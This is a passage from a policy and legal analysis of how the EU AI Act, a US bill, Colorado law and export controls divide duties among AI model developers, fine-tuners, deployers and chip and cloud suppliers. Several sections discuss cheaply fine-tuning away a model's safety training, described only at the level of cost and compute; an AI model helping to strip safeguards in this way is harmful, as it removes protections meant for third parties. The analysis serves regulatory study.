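The fallback would not change this result, since 3.3×10^24 is well over 100 times what the firm used. Even if the firm had started from a much smaller model, just above the 10^23 threshold for general-purpose models, it would have stayed below the line. The law firm CMS's guide *General-purpose AI models* advises companies in this position to record why their changes don't make them model providers. The firm is still the provider of its product, and CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) notes that a company whose change turns a product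 into a high-risk system may become that system's provider.

The fallback matters more when the modifier uses more compute. Suppose a company uses 10^25 operations to modify the same model. If it knows the original training compute, it is at a tenth of the 10^26 threshold. If it doesn't, it is at three times the fallback threshold of 3.3×10^24 and takes on the full duties for systemic risk. The European Commission's summary of what developers must tell integrators includes the model's architecture and parameters but does not mention training compute, so a modifier should ask for the figure in its contract. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) also treats contracts as a practical way to divide these responsibilities, because the law does not always make clear who bears them.

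It can also be unclear who modified a model. Many firms fine-tune a closed-weight model by sending data to the developer, which runs the training on its own servers. The Commission would consider who controls the weights, among other factors. If it concluded that the developer had made the change, the result would count as a later stage of the developer's existing model, regardless of how much computing power the change required.

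If a model's original developer has clearly ruled out its distribution and use in the EU, a company that builds the model into a product and sells that product there becomes the model's provider, even if it hasn't changed the model. The company would then have to document training it did not carry out, which is a strong reason to choose another model.

### Cheap changes, small copies and mixtures

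The one-third test works well for ordinary fine-tuning, where it spares thousands of small firms duties they could hardly perform. It works less well when the effect of a change has little to do with the compute used to make it.

**Removing safeguards.** A modifier may retrain a model to answer requests that its developer trained it to refuse, such as requests about chemical weapons. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* cites one study in which researchers cheaply removed the safety training from a version of Meta's Llama 2, and another in which fine-tuning weakened a model's safety even though the users did not intend it. Fine-tuning the example developer's model on 10 million tokens would take 6×10^19 operations, which is less than a millionth of the compute line. It would use about 34 chip-hours and cost less than $70 at the price assumed earlier.

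The Commission could still treat a modifier who used a third or less of the original compute as a provider, because the test in its guidelines is whether the model's systemic risk changed significantly, and compute is only an indication of that. But its public summary says that modifiers become providers "specifically when" they use more than a third. A modifier who relied on that sentence would have a good argument that they are not a provider.

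The compute test does not cover everyone who removes safeguards, because it applies only to providers, who place a model on the market in the course of a commercial activity. The hospital attacker, who strips the safeguards from a private copy and shares it with nobody, is not a provider, however much compute the change takes. Someone who uploads the altered copy for others might be a provider, but a hobbyist could argue that the upload was not commercial.

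**Distillation.** A company that trains a smaller model on a larger one's answers is the provider of the smaller model under the ordinary rules. It is harder to determine whether the smaller model has systemic risk. Suppose the example developer's model, with 10^12 parameters, generates 10^12 tokens of text. At two operations per parameter per token, this takes 2×10^24 operations. Training a model of 10^11 parameters on that text takes another 6×10^23. The larger model's training does not count, so the total is 2.6×10^24, about a quarter of the EU threshold.

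If the company keeps only the best tenth of the answers, the parent model must generate ten times as much text. The Commission counts discarded samples, so the total rises to about 2.1×10^25 and the small model is presumed to have systemic risk. However, the Commission does not count computing used to generate publicly accessible synthetic data, so a company that published everything it generated could apparently reduce the total to 6×10^23 without making the model any less capable.

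**Merged models.** Suppose two companies fine-tune the same base model, one for programming and one for chemistry, and a third company averages their weights, which takes almost no computing. When the Commission decides whether the merged model passes 10^25 FLOP, it counts the training behind all the combined weights. But the guidelines don't specify which parent model is the "original" for the one-third test, or whether training that somebody else paid for counts as part of the modification. If it doesn't, the third company has no provider's duties for a model that may have abilities neither parent had.

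Three companies could modify the same small model in turn, each adding 30 percent of its original training compute. If the original took 3×10^23 operations, each company would use 9×10^22, which costs only about $100,000. Together they would add 90 percent of the original compute, but none would cross the threshold for becoming a provider, whereas a single company that did all three rounds would. The guidelines do not address this case. The obvious fix is to add up all the changes since a provider last took responsibility, but the last company in the series would then need to know what the earlier ones had done.

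### Testing the change instead of counting it

*A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025), an outside study published by the Commission's research centre, proposes the alternative of looking at how much a model's behaviour has changed. A tester could compare the original and modified models' abilities across many tasks, or their answers to the same questions. A method requiring less work would rely on facts about the modification, such as the computing power and data it used, once experiments had shown how well those facts predict a change in behaviour.

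A behavioural test would detect a $70 change that removes safeguards, provided that its questions include dangerous ones, and would not flag an expensive change that only makes the model run faster. But someone would still have to decide how much change makes a new model. Pacchiardi and colleagues accept that there is no objective threshold and leave the choice to lawyers and policymakers. Like any capability trigger, a behavioural threshold would also give companies a reason not to test their models.

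Hacker and Holweg, in *The regulation of fine-tuning*, would combine the two methods. Their test keeps a compute threshold but adds "consequence scanning", a check for risks that a change introduces or increases. Several of the changes they describe involve no training. For example, a factory might connect a model to its maintenance manuals. If the manuals are out of date, the model's answers could endanger workers, but a test that counts only training compute would miss this risk because the weights haven't changed.

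Under their most useful proposal, the developer would test the original model under general conditions, the modifier would test its own version in the setting where people will use it, and somebody would keep a copy of the original. If the loan tool later proved to be biased, an investigator could run the same applications through both versions. A bias that appeared only in the modified version would point to the software firm's training. This comparison is much better than having each company blame the other, but it won't settle every case. The bias may arise from the original and the added training together, and a developer that retires a closed model may leave nothing to compare.

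### Could a small fine-tuner become a frontier developer?

The July text of the FRONTIER Act, a U.S. House of Representatives bill, includes in a model's compute the original training run and any later fine-tuning or other substantial modification "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". It has no one-third test. The compute for the loan tool's model is therefore 3×10^26 plus 2×10^22, about three times the federal threshold.

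The EU would count computing power the same way when deciding whether the software firm's model has systemic risk. But the EU has a separate test for who the provider is, and the bill does not. The bill defines a frontier developer as an entity that "has trained, or initiated the training of" a frontier model using enough computing power. On a literal reading, the firm is a frontier developer because it has trained a model whose total training compute exceeds 10^26 operations.

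The definition is better read as requiring the firm itself to have used that much computing. Otherwise, a student who fine-tuned a large open-weight model with little computing could be a frontier developer, which Congress is very unlikely to intend. But the definition does not require the original training run to be by the same company, so a court could disagree.

If it did, the firm would still be exempt from most of the requirements because it falls below the bill's revenue and spending thresholds for large developers. It would not need a safety framework, an annual audit, registration, regular summaries of the risk from internal use, or a licensed verifier.

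The firm would still have to publish release reports and report critical safety incidents. Much of the release report would be easy, because it has to cover risk assessments made under a developer's framework and the firm would have no framework. The incident rule would be harder to follow, because the firm would have to recognise a loss of control in a model it didn't build. The firm might also not know that the bill covers it, since the original developer may never have disclosed how much compute it used and the bill has no fallback figure.

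Congress could prevent this by adding a sentence on who counts as the developer of a modified model. The Under Secretary must define "substantial modification" within 180 days of enactment, but that term concerns changes in how a company deploys a model, such as a new feature or the release of its weights. Defining it would not clearly settle who the developer is.

### Three ways to regulate modifiers

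Williams, Schuett and Anderljung describe three options for legislatures in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*. A legislature can directly regulate those who modify a model, require the original developer to limit the risk from modifications, or rely on guidance and existing liability law.

Direct duties on those who modify a model could include testing it for new dangerous capabilities and reporting incidents. These duties would give the regulator power over the company that made the change. But there are many modifiers, from individuals to large corporations, and many of them know too little about the original model to test it properly. A rule that covered all of them would mostly burden people who pose no danger.

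Duties on the original developer would involve far fewer companies than duties on modifiers. A developer that hosts the fine-tuning can screen the customer's data, test the result and refuse to run it, but it cannot predict every modification. If its precautions failed, a regulator with powers only over the developer might be unable to act against the modifier.

Guidance takes few resources to produce and would help a software firm that wants to be careful, but it would not stop someone from removing safeguards on purpose.

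The paper recommends guidance for both groups, some duties for original developers, and readiness to add narrow duties for modifiers who can still raise the risk to an unacceptable level. This order makes sense for closed-weight models, where the developer can see the modification happen. For open-weight models, the case for a narrow duty on modifiers is already stronger. A law could require anyone who distributes a modified version of a systemic-risk model to check whether its safeguards still work, regardless of how much the modification cost. The check would take much less work than a full risk assessment, but the original developer would have to supply suitable tests, and some test questions would be too dangerous to publish.

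### What the open-source exemption covers

The AI Act exempts qualifying open-source providers from preparing the technical file and the documents for integrators, and exempts those outside the EU from appointing a representative there. They must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data because, as the European Commission explains, publishing a model's weights reveals little about the data used to train it.

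The licence must let anyone use, change and redistribute the model for free. These terms would disqualify it:

- a limit to research or non-commercial use
- an extra licence for companies with more than a certain number of users
- a ban on passing the model on
- a separate commercial licence for particular uses

The developer may require credit, or require others to share their versions on the same terms. It may also forbid uses that would seriously endanger public safety or fundamental rights, if the restriction is proportionate. It can sell optional support, but it cannot make the model available only on its own website if it charges for access or shows advertisements there.

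Integrators that build on a model covered by the exemption can still read much of what they would otherwise have received as customers, because the developer must publish certain information to qualify. This includes the weights, the architecture and information on how to use the model, including its capabilities and limitations.

The example developer could not use the exemption, however permissive its licence, because its model has systemic risk. This limit is sensible, because the exemption is based on the transparency that openness provides, and knowing a model's architecture does not stop anyone from using the model to attack a hospital.

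### After the weights are public

Article 55 duties continue for as long as the model is on the market, and the Commission expects providers to assess and reduce risks throughout a model's life. A developer that publishes the weights loses most of its ability to do this. The Commission can order a provider to recall a model, but recalling an open-weight model would do little more than remove the official download.

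One response is to lighten the duties that apply after release. Teichmann accepts that some of these duties become impractical, and Hacker and Holweg argue that the original provider generally should not be liable for risks that arise only from how others apply the model, unless, for example, it failed to warn of known limitations. A duty that no developer can perform protects nobody and could amount to a ban on open models that help researchers and small firms.

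The other response is to ask more of developers before release, as the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* does. The FRONTIER Act does this to a small extent by treating the release of weights as a substantial modification. A developer that already sells access to a model would have to publish a new report by the day it released the weights. MiniMax went further without any such rule when it removed some capabilities from the public version of M4.

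These positions are easier to combine than their supporters sometimes suggest. A developer can have fewer duties after release because it had more before. The pre-release assessment should then assume that the safeguards can be removed. If $70 of fine-tuning can undo a model's refusals, a test that shows it refusing to write attack code is very weak evidence of what the open version will do. The developer should fine-tune a copy for the dangerous task and measure what that copy can do.

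After releasing a model's weights, the developer can still publish flaws it discovers, offer a corrected version and warn the companies it knows are hosting the old one. It should keep those duties because it can carry them out without controlling the copies.

The main disagreement is over whether to release a model that fails such a test. Supporters of release can argue that withholding it achieves little if an equally capable model is already available to download. The EU's Code of Practice reflects similar reasoning when it drops its security commitment for models less capable than one whose weights are public. This reasoning is reasonable for theft but risky as a general rule for release, because each dangerous model would be used to justify releasing the next, and no developer would have to answer for the combined risk. A regulator could allow the comparison only with models that had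 themselves passed an assessment.

Suppose the attacker in the hospital case used an open-weight model and removed its safeguards at home. There would be no separate modifier to share the responsibility, and the developer could not have monitored or blocked the attacker's use. Under the AI Act, the main question would be whether the developer had assessed the risk of someone removing the safeguards before it published the weights. It could hardly call this unforeseeable when researchers had already shown how little it cost.

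## How are duties split between developers and deployers?

The software firm in the loan example adds far too little training to become responsible for the developer's model. It is responsible for the loan tool, though, and the EU AI Act gives it more duties for that tool than the developer or the bank. The Act treats scoring people's creditworthiness as high-risk. It exempts some products in high-risk fields from the high-risk rules because they only prepare a decision that a person then makes, but not products that profile people, as a loan-screening tool does.

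These duties don't apply to credit scoring until 2 December 2027, and tools already on sale by then can stay exempt until their design changes significantly. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that the exemption covers every unit of a type and model if one unit was lawfully on the market before the deadline. The firm therefore has a reason to sell its first copy in November 2027 and change as little as possible afterwards. This is a bad incentive because the product's faults may appear only in use.

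### What the developer tells the software firm

Article 53 requires the developer to help integrators understand what its model can and cannot do, and Annex XII lists the minimum contents:

- the tasks the model is meant for and the kinds of product it suits
- the usage policy and the licence
- the release date, architecture and number of parameters
- the types and maximum size of inputs and outputs
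- the tools and instructions needed to build the model into a product
- where relevant, the type and origin of the training data and how the developer selected it

Teichmann compares this information with a "model card", a standard summary of a model that can include test results for different groups of people. Annex XII doesn't mention such results. The list gives an engineer enough to connect the model to a bank's records, but not enough to tell whether the model treats loan applicants fairly.

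The software firm can't fill this gap from its own data. It trained the model on about 3.3 billion tokens, while the developer used 50 trillion. The firm can therefore describe in detail less than 0.01% of the training text, and depends on the developer's summary for the rest.

### What the software firm must do

As the provider of a high-risk system, the firm must set up a risk management process that continues for as long as the tool is in use. The firm must use this process to identify how the tool could harm people's health, safety or rights, including through foreseeable misuse, and then reduce those risks. It must also check its data for bias, design the tool to allow human oversight and record events automatically, and write instructions for the bank.

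The technical file has to include the tool's accuracy for the specific groups of people on whom the bank will use it. An overall figure can hide large differences between groups. Suppose the firm tests the tool on 10,000 past loan files and it is right in 93.5 percent of them. If 9,000 files come from the majority group and the tool is right in 95 percent of those, it is right in only 80 percent of the remaining 1,000, so its error rate is four times as high for the smaller group.

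To run this test, the firm needs to know which group each applicant belongs to. It may use sensitive data for this purpose under strict conditions. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) gives deployers such as the bank the same permission as model developers, but only the provider of a high-risk system has to look for bias.

Before selling the tool, the firm must assess whether it meets all these requirements. For credit scoring, the firm does this without an outside body, then signs a declaration and registers the tool in an EU database. After the sale, it must monitor the tool's performance and report serious incidents. These include breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, so a pattern of discriminatory refusals could count. The firm would generally have 15 days to report it.

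Small and medium-sized firms can use a simplified form for the technical file, and any firm can scale its quality management to its size. But the European Parliament and Council kept the required level of protection the same, so a firm with 20 employees still has to find out whether its tool discriminates.

### What the bank must do

Article 26 requires the bank to follow the software firm's instructions and make sure the data it enters is relevant. The bank must assign trained people to oversee the tool, monitor the results, and stop using the tool if it appears to present a risk. It must also tell applicants that it uses the tool. The Act's most direct protection for applicants is Article 86, which lets a rejected applicant ask for a clear explanation of the tool's role in the decision.

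According to Teichmann, the bank must keep the tool's logs for at least six months. That is long enough to investigate a sudden fault, but it may be too short to show that the tool misjudged a group's ability to repay, because borrowers can take a year or more to fall behind.

Human oversight is probably the weakest of these safeguards. Reed and colleagues warn that people who review an AI's recommendations may stop judging independently and simply approve them. A loan officer who must check 200 files in an eight-hour day has less than two and a half minutes for each. The bank can meet its oversight duty properly only if it gives the officer enough time and the authority to disagree.

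Before using the tool, the bank must also carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment under Article 27. The assessment describes how and how often the bank will use the tool, who is likely to be affected and how, who will oversee the tool, and what the bank will do if something goes wrong. Article 27 covers public bodies and only some private deployers, including lenders that score individuals. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Commission has published a draft template for the assessment and will take comments until 15 January 2027. Once the template is final, the bank must use it and send the results to the national authority.

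The bank can reuse relevant parts of its data protection assessment, but the two assessments cover different risks. A tool could handle applicants' data lawfully and still turn down too many people from one group.

### How a bank can become a provider

The split between the software firm and the bank can change. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25*, the official text as amended, sets out three ways in which a deployer or another company takes on a provider's duties. The company can put its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modify one, or change the purpose of an AI system that was not high-risk so that it becomes high-risk.

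A modification is substantial if the original conformity assessment did not foresee it and it either affects compliance with the high-risk rules or changes the system's purpose. CERRE, the Centre on Regulation in Europe, works through several variations of a recruitment tool. Its reasoning carries over to the loan tool fairly easily:

| What the bank does | Likely result |
|---|---|
| Sells the tool to smaller lenders under its own brand | Becomes the provider, though a contract can allocate the duties differently |
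| Adds a feature that judges applicants from video interviews | Probably becomes the provider |
| Uses the tool to screen job candidates | Probably becomes the provider, because hiring is a separate high-risk use |
| Moves the cut-off score with a control the software firm supplied | Depends on whether the firm's assessment covered that setting |
| Retrains the tool every year on recent applications | Depends on whether the firm planned for this and how the results change |
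| Builds a tool that has a general chatbot rank loan applicants | Becomes the provider of a high-risk system |
| Lets staff use the chatbot to summarise loan files | Unclear |

The software firm's choice of what to test can therefore affect whether the bank later counts as a provider. If the firm tests the tool at every cut-off score from 500 to 700, the bank can change the cut-off within that range and remain a deployer. If the firm tests only a cut-off of 620, the same change might make the bank a provider. A broader assessment costs the firm more, and CERRE describes the assessment's scope as a strategic choice that determines who will have to pay for later checks.

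The test works less well for products that depend on each other. In one of CERRE's examples, a hospital uses four AI systems from different vendors. The first estimates each patient's risk before surgery, and its score affects how the second recommends anaesthetics and when the third raises an alarm on the ward. The third system's output then helps the fourth allocate beds. The first vendor makes a planned update that improves accuracy for elderly patients. Nobody has substantially modified anything, but the second and third systems now receive scores unlike those their makers tested them on, and the third system's alarm may go off too late.

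Many small updates to a single product can have a similar effect. CERRE suggests that regulators could periodically check whether a series of minor changes adds up to a substantial one, but warns that this would create more work. These checks are a good idea for changes by one company, but they wouldn't help the hospital, where somebody has to test the whole chain and only the hospital can see it.

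### What the earlier provider still owes

If the bank takes over as provider, the software firm stops being the provider of that system but must still cooperate. The AI Act Service Desk marks three duties as additions from 2026: sharing enough technical documentation to assess compliance, disclosing known limitations and failures, and giving the new provider targeted access for testing.

The earlier provider can avoid these obligations by clearly specifying that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. For example, a company that sells a general chatbot can put this in its terms of use. If a bank ignores the term and uses the chatbot to rank loan applicants, the bank has a provider's full duties and no right under this provision to the chatbot company's help.

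This exception is reasonable for a company that doesn't want the business, but a seller can also include the sentence as a precaution and keep accepting fees from lenders. CERRE asks whether sellers should have to back the restriction with technical safeguards, which would make it harder to use as a formality.

The original provider may also have to help a company it has never heard of. The Act doesn't appear to require a company that modifies a system to inform the original provider, and a provider with thousands of customers can hardly monitor what each one does with its product.

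### What contracts can change

In the main version of the loan example, the software firm builds its own product from a model, so it is a provider whether or not any of Article 25's three triggers applies. Its claim on the developer comes from Article 53 and from another paragraph of Article 25, which requires the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information, access and other help the provider needs. *EU lawmakers set to agree on tighter value chain duties in AI Act changes* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in March that Parliament's negotiators wanted to extend cooperation duties to developers of general-purpose models. The final text adds "AI model" to the list of supplies that require a written agreement.

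Schnurr (2026), in *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain*, a companion to the CERRE paper by the same author, points out that this paragraph has no exception for suppliers that forbid high-risk uses. He would let them rule out such uses in their terms, unless they have a contract concerning the high-risk product and their conduct or the circumstances show that they knew of the use and accepted it. Under that reading, a developer that advertises its model to lenders couldn't rely on a sentence in its usage policy. (Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft supported the project. Large suppliers would benefit from narrow duties, though Schnurr's condition also limits their escape.)

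A usage policy can also impose conditions instead of a ban. If the developer allows lending tools only where a person reviews each refusal, the software firm has to build that step into its product and include it in the bank's instructions. Article 26 then legally obliges the bank to follow those instructions, including the review requirement.

The type of contract can determine who the provider is. Engler and Renda (2022) noticed this in the original draft of the EU's AI Act, in *Reconciling the AI Value Chain with the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act*. If a bank buys a finished tool, the software firm is the provider. If the bank commissions a tool and puts it into service under its own name, the bank is the provider, even though the contractor wrote all of it and the bank may not understand how it works. The final Act still counts companies that have a system developed for them as providers,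 so a contractor that wants to avoid the provider's duties has a reason to offer custom work.

Liability caps and indemnities (promises to cover another party's losses) affect who pays for a failure, but they do not change who has the duty to prevent it. Suppose the software firm pays the developer $200,000 a year, and the contract caps the developer's liability at one year's fees. If a bias in the developer's model leads to $3 million in repairs and compensation, the firm can recover at most $200,000 from the developer. If the firm has also agreed to indemnify the developer against claims involving the loan tool, it may have to pay the developer's costs too. The bank, a much larger company, may also have insisted on full compensation from the firm.

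Contract terms can leave the smallest company with most of the cost of a fault it had no way to find. Such terms also weaken the developer's incentive to look for it. They don't bind the loan applicant, who signed neither contract, or a regulator that fines the firm for failing to test its tool.

Outsiders can't easily tell how common these exact terms are, because large customers negotiate in private. Smaller customers seem to start from a weak bargaining position, given the take-it-or-leave-it contracts Cobbe and colleagues describe.

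### Why a small integrator may not get what it needs

In a study funded by the Future of Life Institute, Engler and Renda warned that a company building on another developer's general-purpose model might find it difficult or impossible to comply fully with the Act. They wanted the Act to discourage high-risk products that access such models only over the internet, because the product's provider could not fully observe or control the model. Legislators chose to put duties on model developers as well. This was the better choice, because a de facto ban would have kept many capable models out of medicine and lending, but it left companies that build on these models dependent on what developers are willing to disclose.

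The software firm may have no contract with the developer. Schnurr describes the common case in which a customer gets a model through a cloud company that hosts models from several developers. The firm can negotiate with the cloud company, but that company knows little about how the developer trained the model. The firm must also keep the logs under its control, but the logs that would explain an odd result may be on the cloud company's or the developer's servers.

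Even a firm with a direct contract can ask only about what it knows to ask about. If the developer updates the model without telling the firm, and the new version penalizes employment gaps more heavily, the firm has no reason to ask. Schnurr therefore recommends that agreements require suppliers both to answer questions and to report changes and newly discovered risks without being asked.

Suppliers also have legitimate reasons to refuse requests for information. Details of a security weakness could help an attacker, and a competitor might learn from test results or data sources. Answering vague questions could take a developer with thousands of customers a lot of time. Schnurr would limit requests to what a specific legal duty requires, and allow broader ones where the supplier's input has more influence on the product's risk. Under that test, the software firm could ask a lot about the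 model, which largely determines the tool's behaviour, and much less about the database program that stores the results.

For the most sensitive information, he proposes that a regulator or a trusted private body examine it and tell the integrator only whether the supplier's measures are adequate. This would help a small firm more than long documentation it lacks the staff to read. A private body could do this under an ordinary contract. However, it is unclear under the Act as written whether a supplier would fulfill its duty by sending the information to a regulator instead of the integrator.

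Schnurr also proposes passing information step by step along existing contracts, instead of having each integrator sign an agreement with every supplier. Suppose a product draws on 25 models and services, and 100 firms build high-risk tools on it. If each firm needed an agreement with the product's maker and every supplier, there would be 2,600 agreements. If each firm dealt only with the maker, and the maker dealt with its suppliers, there would be 125.

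One uncooperative company in the middle of the supply chain can block information from everyone further up, and the integrator has no contract with those companies. Article 25 doesn't specify what suppliers owe their own customers when the information is meant for someone further down. An integrator that gets too little information can complain to the AI Office. The Office may also publish voluntary model terms for contracts, which could fill the gap in Article 25 if large developers accepted them. Until then, the practical option for a small firm is to choose its model partly by how much the developer discloses, which may mean giving up the most capable one.

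### AI agents choose their own tools

All these duties depend on knowing what a product is for. Suppose the bank buys a general AI agent as an office assistant, and an employee tells it to clear a backlog of loan applications. The agent searches the web for information on the applicants, estimates who will repay, and sorts the files by those estimates. It has now done credit scoring, although its maker sold it as an assistant and nobody at the bank decided to use it for that.

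Article 25 makes a company the provider when it changes a system's purpose. The bank would say it only asked for help with a backlog, and the maker would say it never offered a lending tool. CERRE concludes that the rule fits badly when a system's effective purpose emerges from its own behaviour. Setting a very low threshold for becoming a provider would not solve this, because thousands of ordinary chatbot users would become providers of high-risk systems, which might include a university lecturer who had a chatbot draft exam questions.

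Reed and colleagues explain the difficulty by distinguishing goals from solutions. The user still sets the goal, but the agent chooses how to achieve it and may recruit other agents or outside services. Its behaviour can also drift as it gathers experience.

Testing in advance is therefore less informative than it is for a fixed product. *Regulating AI Agents* describes trials in which Anthropic's Claude ran an office vending machine. An improved version did much better in Anthropic's own offices, then lost more than $1,000 at the Wall Street Journal, where it gave away a games console and ordered live fish. These were informal experiments from 2025, and models have become much more capable since, but the trials still illustrate how an agent that does well in one workplace can fail in another, where people treat it differently.

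The duty to have written agreements with suppliers is also hard to apply. An agent may call a search engine or data service that neither the bank nor the agent's maker chose in advance. Schnurr notes that the service's provider may not know it is part of a high-risk system, and that a free website usually doesn't qualify for the exemption for open-source suppliers. He would limit the duty to suppliers with a direct contract concerning the high-risk product. This is fair to the website's operator, but it leaves no supplier responsible for data that could decide whether somebody gets a loan.

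The 2026 analyses propose different remedies. CERRE wants the AI Office to give guidance on when using a general system becomes high-risk, and on how makers and users share responsibility for an agent. Reed and colleagues would keep the organisation that uses the agent primarily responsible, and want regulators to take a more active role instead of reviewing failures afterwards. *Regulating AI Agents* argues that occasional checks and disclosure by providers can't deal with a product that acts continuously and has many companies behind it.

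Guidance alone probably won't be enough, because the problem is the concept of intended purpose itself. A more workable rule would be based on what a deployer, such as a bank, permits an AI agent to do. The bank decides whether the agent can open loan files, search for applicants online or send a refusal, and it can restrict the agent to a list of approved tools. A deployer that gives an agent the power to influence loan decisions could have the duties for credit scoring, whether or not anyone called the agent a lending tool. The developer would have to supply working controls and reliable logs, since the bank can't enforce limits that the product doesn't support.

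This would not solve everything. An agent with access to email could influence a loan decision without opening a loan file, and a small bank might not know which permissions are dangerous. But a list of permissions exists before the agent starts work, and an inspector can check it.

### Colorado's two roles

Colorado's original AI Act, Senate Bill 24-205, also divided duties between developers and deployers. It became law in 2024 and covered decisions on matters such as loans, jobs and housing. Both had to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination. Developers had to give deployers information about a system's uses, data and known risks. Deployers had to run a risk management programme, assess the system's impact, and let people appeal against adverse decisions.

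Colorado's act counted a company that substantially modified an AI system as a developer. In the loan example, the software firm would have been a developer and the bank a deployer, much as in the EU. The main difference was that the EU gives each company a list of tasks, while Colorado's act also imposed a general duty of care. That duty could cover failures outside any list of tasks, but it gave companies less certainty.

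The act never took effect in its original form. Legislators postponed it until June 2026, and the state then adopted the 2026 law that apportions fault between developers and deployers in discrimination cases. That law is fairer to a small integrator than a contract that leaves the integrator with the whole loss. But in a case about the loan tool, a court would need, among other evidence, the same test results and logs that the software firm struggles to get from its suppliers.

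## What is asked of chip, cloud and data suppliers?

Few AI safety rules apply to the companies that sell chips, rent out computing power or label data. Their main duties come from export controls, copyright law and one paragraph of the EU AI Act. Regulators are interested in these companies because they are few in number, can see large training runs and can refuse service. A cloud company would almost certainly notice the example developer's order for 100,000 chips over ten weeks.

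### How concentrated are the suppliers?

The filtered version of the supply-chain map by Cen and colleagues has 4,520 organisations and 37,472 links, such as sales, investments and partnerships. A language model extracted the links, and the researchers checked 50 by hand. They found that 45 were right in every detail and one had the wrong status, but they could not check the sources for the other four.

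To measure concentration, the researchers square each company's share of the links and add the squares. Dividing 1 by the total gives the number of equally connected companies that would produce the same concentration. If 20 companies each had 5 percent of the links, the result would be 20.

| Links between companies about | Companies | Share of links held by the top tenth | Equivalent number of equal companies |
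|---|---|---|---|
| Computing and hardware | 740 | 85.5% | 18 |
| Models | 1,204 | 84.6% | 28 |
| Data | 559 | 71.1% | 38 |

Hardware is more concentrated than cloud or data. Nvidia has links to 165 organisations outside its own cluster of frequent partners, while AMD, in second place, has 48. The method probably exaggerates this gap, because the researchers searched for Nvidia by name but not for AMD. They also counted documented relationships rather than revenue, which they expect would show even more concentration. Their conclusion that concentration is rising is less certain. The top tenth's share of links has grown, but so has the effective number of companies, a measure that normally rises as concentration falls.

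Suppliers often own part of their customers. Microsoft had an investment link with OpenAI in all 48 months that the study covers, and Nvidia has invested in xAI, which trains on Nvidia's chips. Such a supplier loses money if it reports its customer or cuts it off. A cloud company that competes with its customer has the opposite incentive, so neither is ideally placed to judge the customer impartially.

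### Who has to identify their customers?

In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies to identify their foreign customers and report any of those customers' training runs that could produce a model useful for cyberattacks. The proposal would also have let the department order them to restrict or close accounts. Rhodium Group's *Shut Out* called such measures "a work in progress", aimed partly at keeping Chinese companies from training large models in data centres with the best chips. President Trump revoked the executive order behind the reporting requirement in January 2025.

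California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed, would have imposed duties on companies that rented out enough computing power to train a model covered by the bill. They would have had to find out who the customer was and what it wanted the computing power for, and be able to shut down the customer's training promptly.

The Remote Access Security Act would let the US Commerce Department regulate foreigners' use of controlled chips over the internet (Latham & Watkins, *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs*). The House passed it on 12 January 2026, but it still needs the Senate's approval and the President's signature. *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (Wise, 2026) tells cloud companies to expect more checks on customers and more documentation of individual transactions.

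None of these proposals appears to have become law. The checks that are law are much narrower and come from the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review for sales of Nvidia's H200 chip and its equivalents to China. The rule, published in the Federal Register, requires the buyer to screen its own customers so that no prohibited party uses the chips remotely. The seller must send BIS a description of that screening and a list of intended remote users in China, Cuba and certain other countries, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*.

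### The licensing rule of November 2026

US companies already needed a licence to sell advanced chips to a Chinese company's foreign subsidiary, as BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirmed in May. But BIS had concluded in 2009, and again in 2014, that providing computing power over the cloud was not subject to export controls, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Chinese companies took advantage of this. iFlyTek, for example, rented access to Nvidia A100 chips through third parties, according to CSIS's *Insight into the U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Update*. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* calls the cloud "a path of least resistance" around the limits on physical exports.

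The new rule took effect on 19 November 2026. Under its main test, a seller needs a licence to export advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the seller knows that the data centre will provide "significant" computing power to companies based in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). The test also covers companies whose ultimate parent is based in one of these places.

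"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance. A chip's score is its peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works with:

989 × 16 ≈ 15,800 for an Nvidia H100

The threshold is therefore about 760 H100 chips, which cost $13 million a year to rent at $2 per chip-hour. At half their peak speed, they would take about ten months to complete a training run of 10^25 operations and more than eight years for one of 10^26. The rule covers Chinese customers far too small to train a frontier model in one data centre. The low threshold makes it harder to assemble a large training run from several sources, but it also affects companies that only want to run an ordinary chatbot.

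Chip sellers have to find out who will use their chips. A Commerce Department rule requires "robust due diligence" on customers, including their direct and indirect owners (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). Sellers also need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where the Commerce Secretary sees a higher risk of diversion. Qualifying buyers with a US headquarters or parent are exempt, but the seller must report those shipments. The rule also covers American chips in foreign-made servers.

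Data centre operators have duties too:

- An operator that already provided significant computing power to such companies must get a licence by 17 February 2027 to continue, or "face future export restrictions".
- An operator that wants to take on Chinese customers later needs a licence before their use passes the threshold, even if it bought its chips second-hand for another purpose.
- An operator must add up the computing in data centres that it runs as one network.

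The threat of future restrictions is credible because a data centre that cannot buy the next generation of chips soon falls behind. But the rule depends on what a company knows, and a shell company can hide its owner. *AI chip export restrictions target China's access to U.S. technology* (Tang, 2026) reports suspicions that Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company, diverted Nvidia chips to China. The rule also makes assertions about the legality of earlier rentals that Morrison Foerster calls contestable. Companies can comment on the rule until 19 January 2027.

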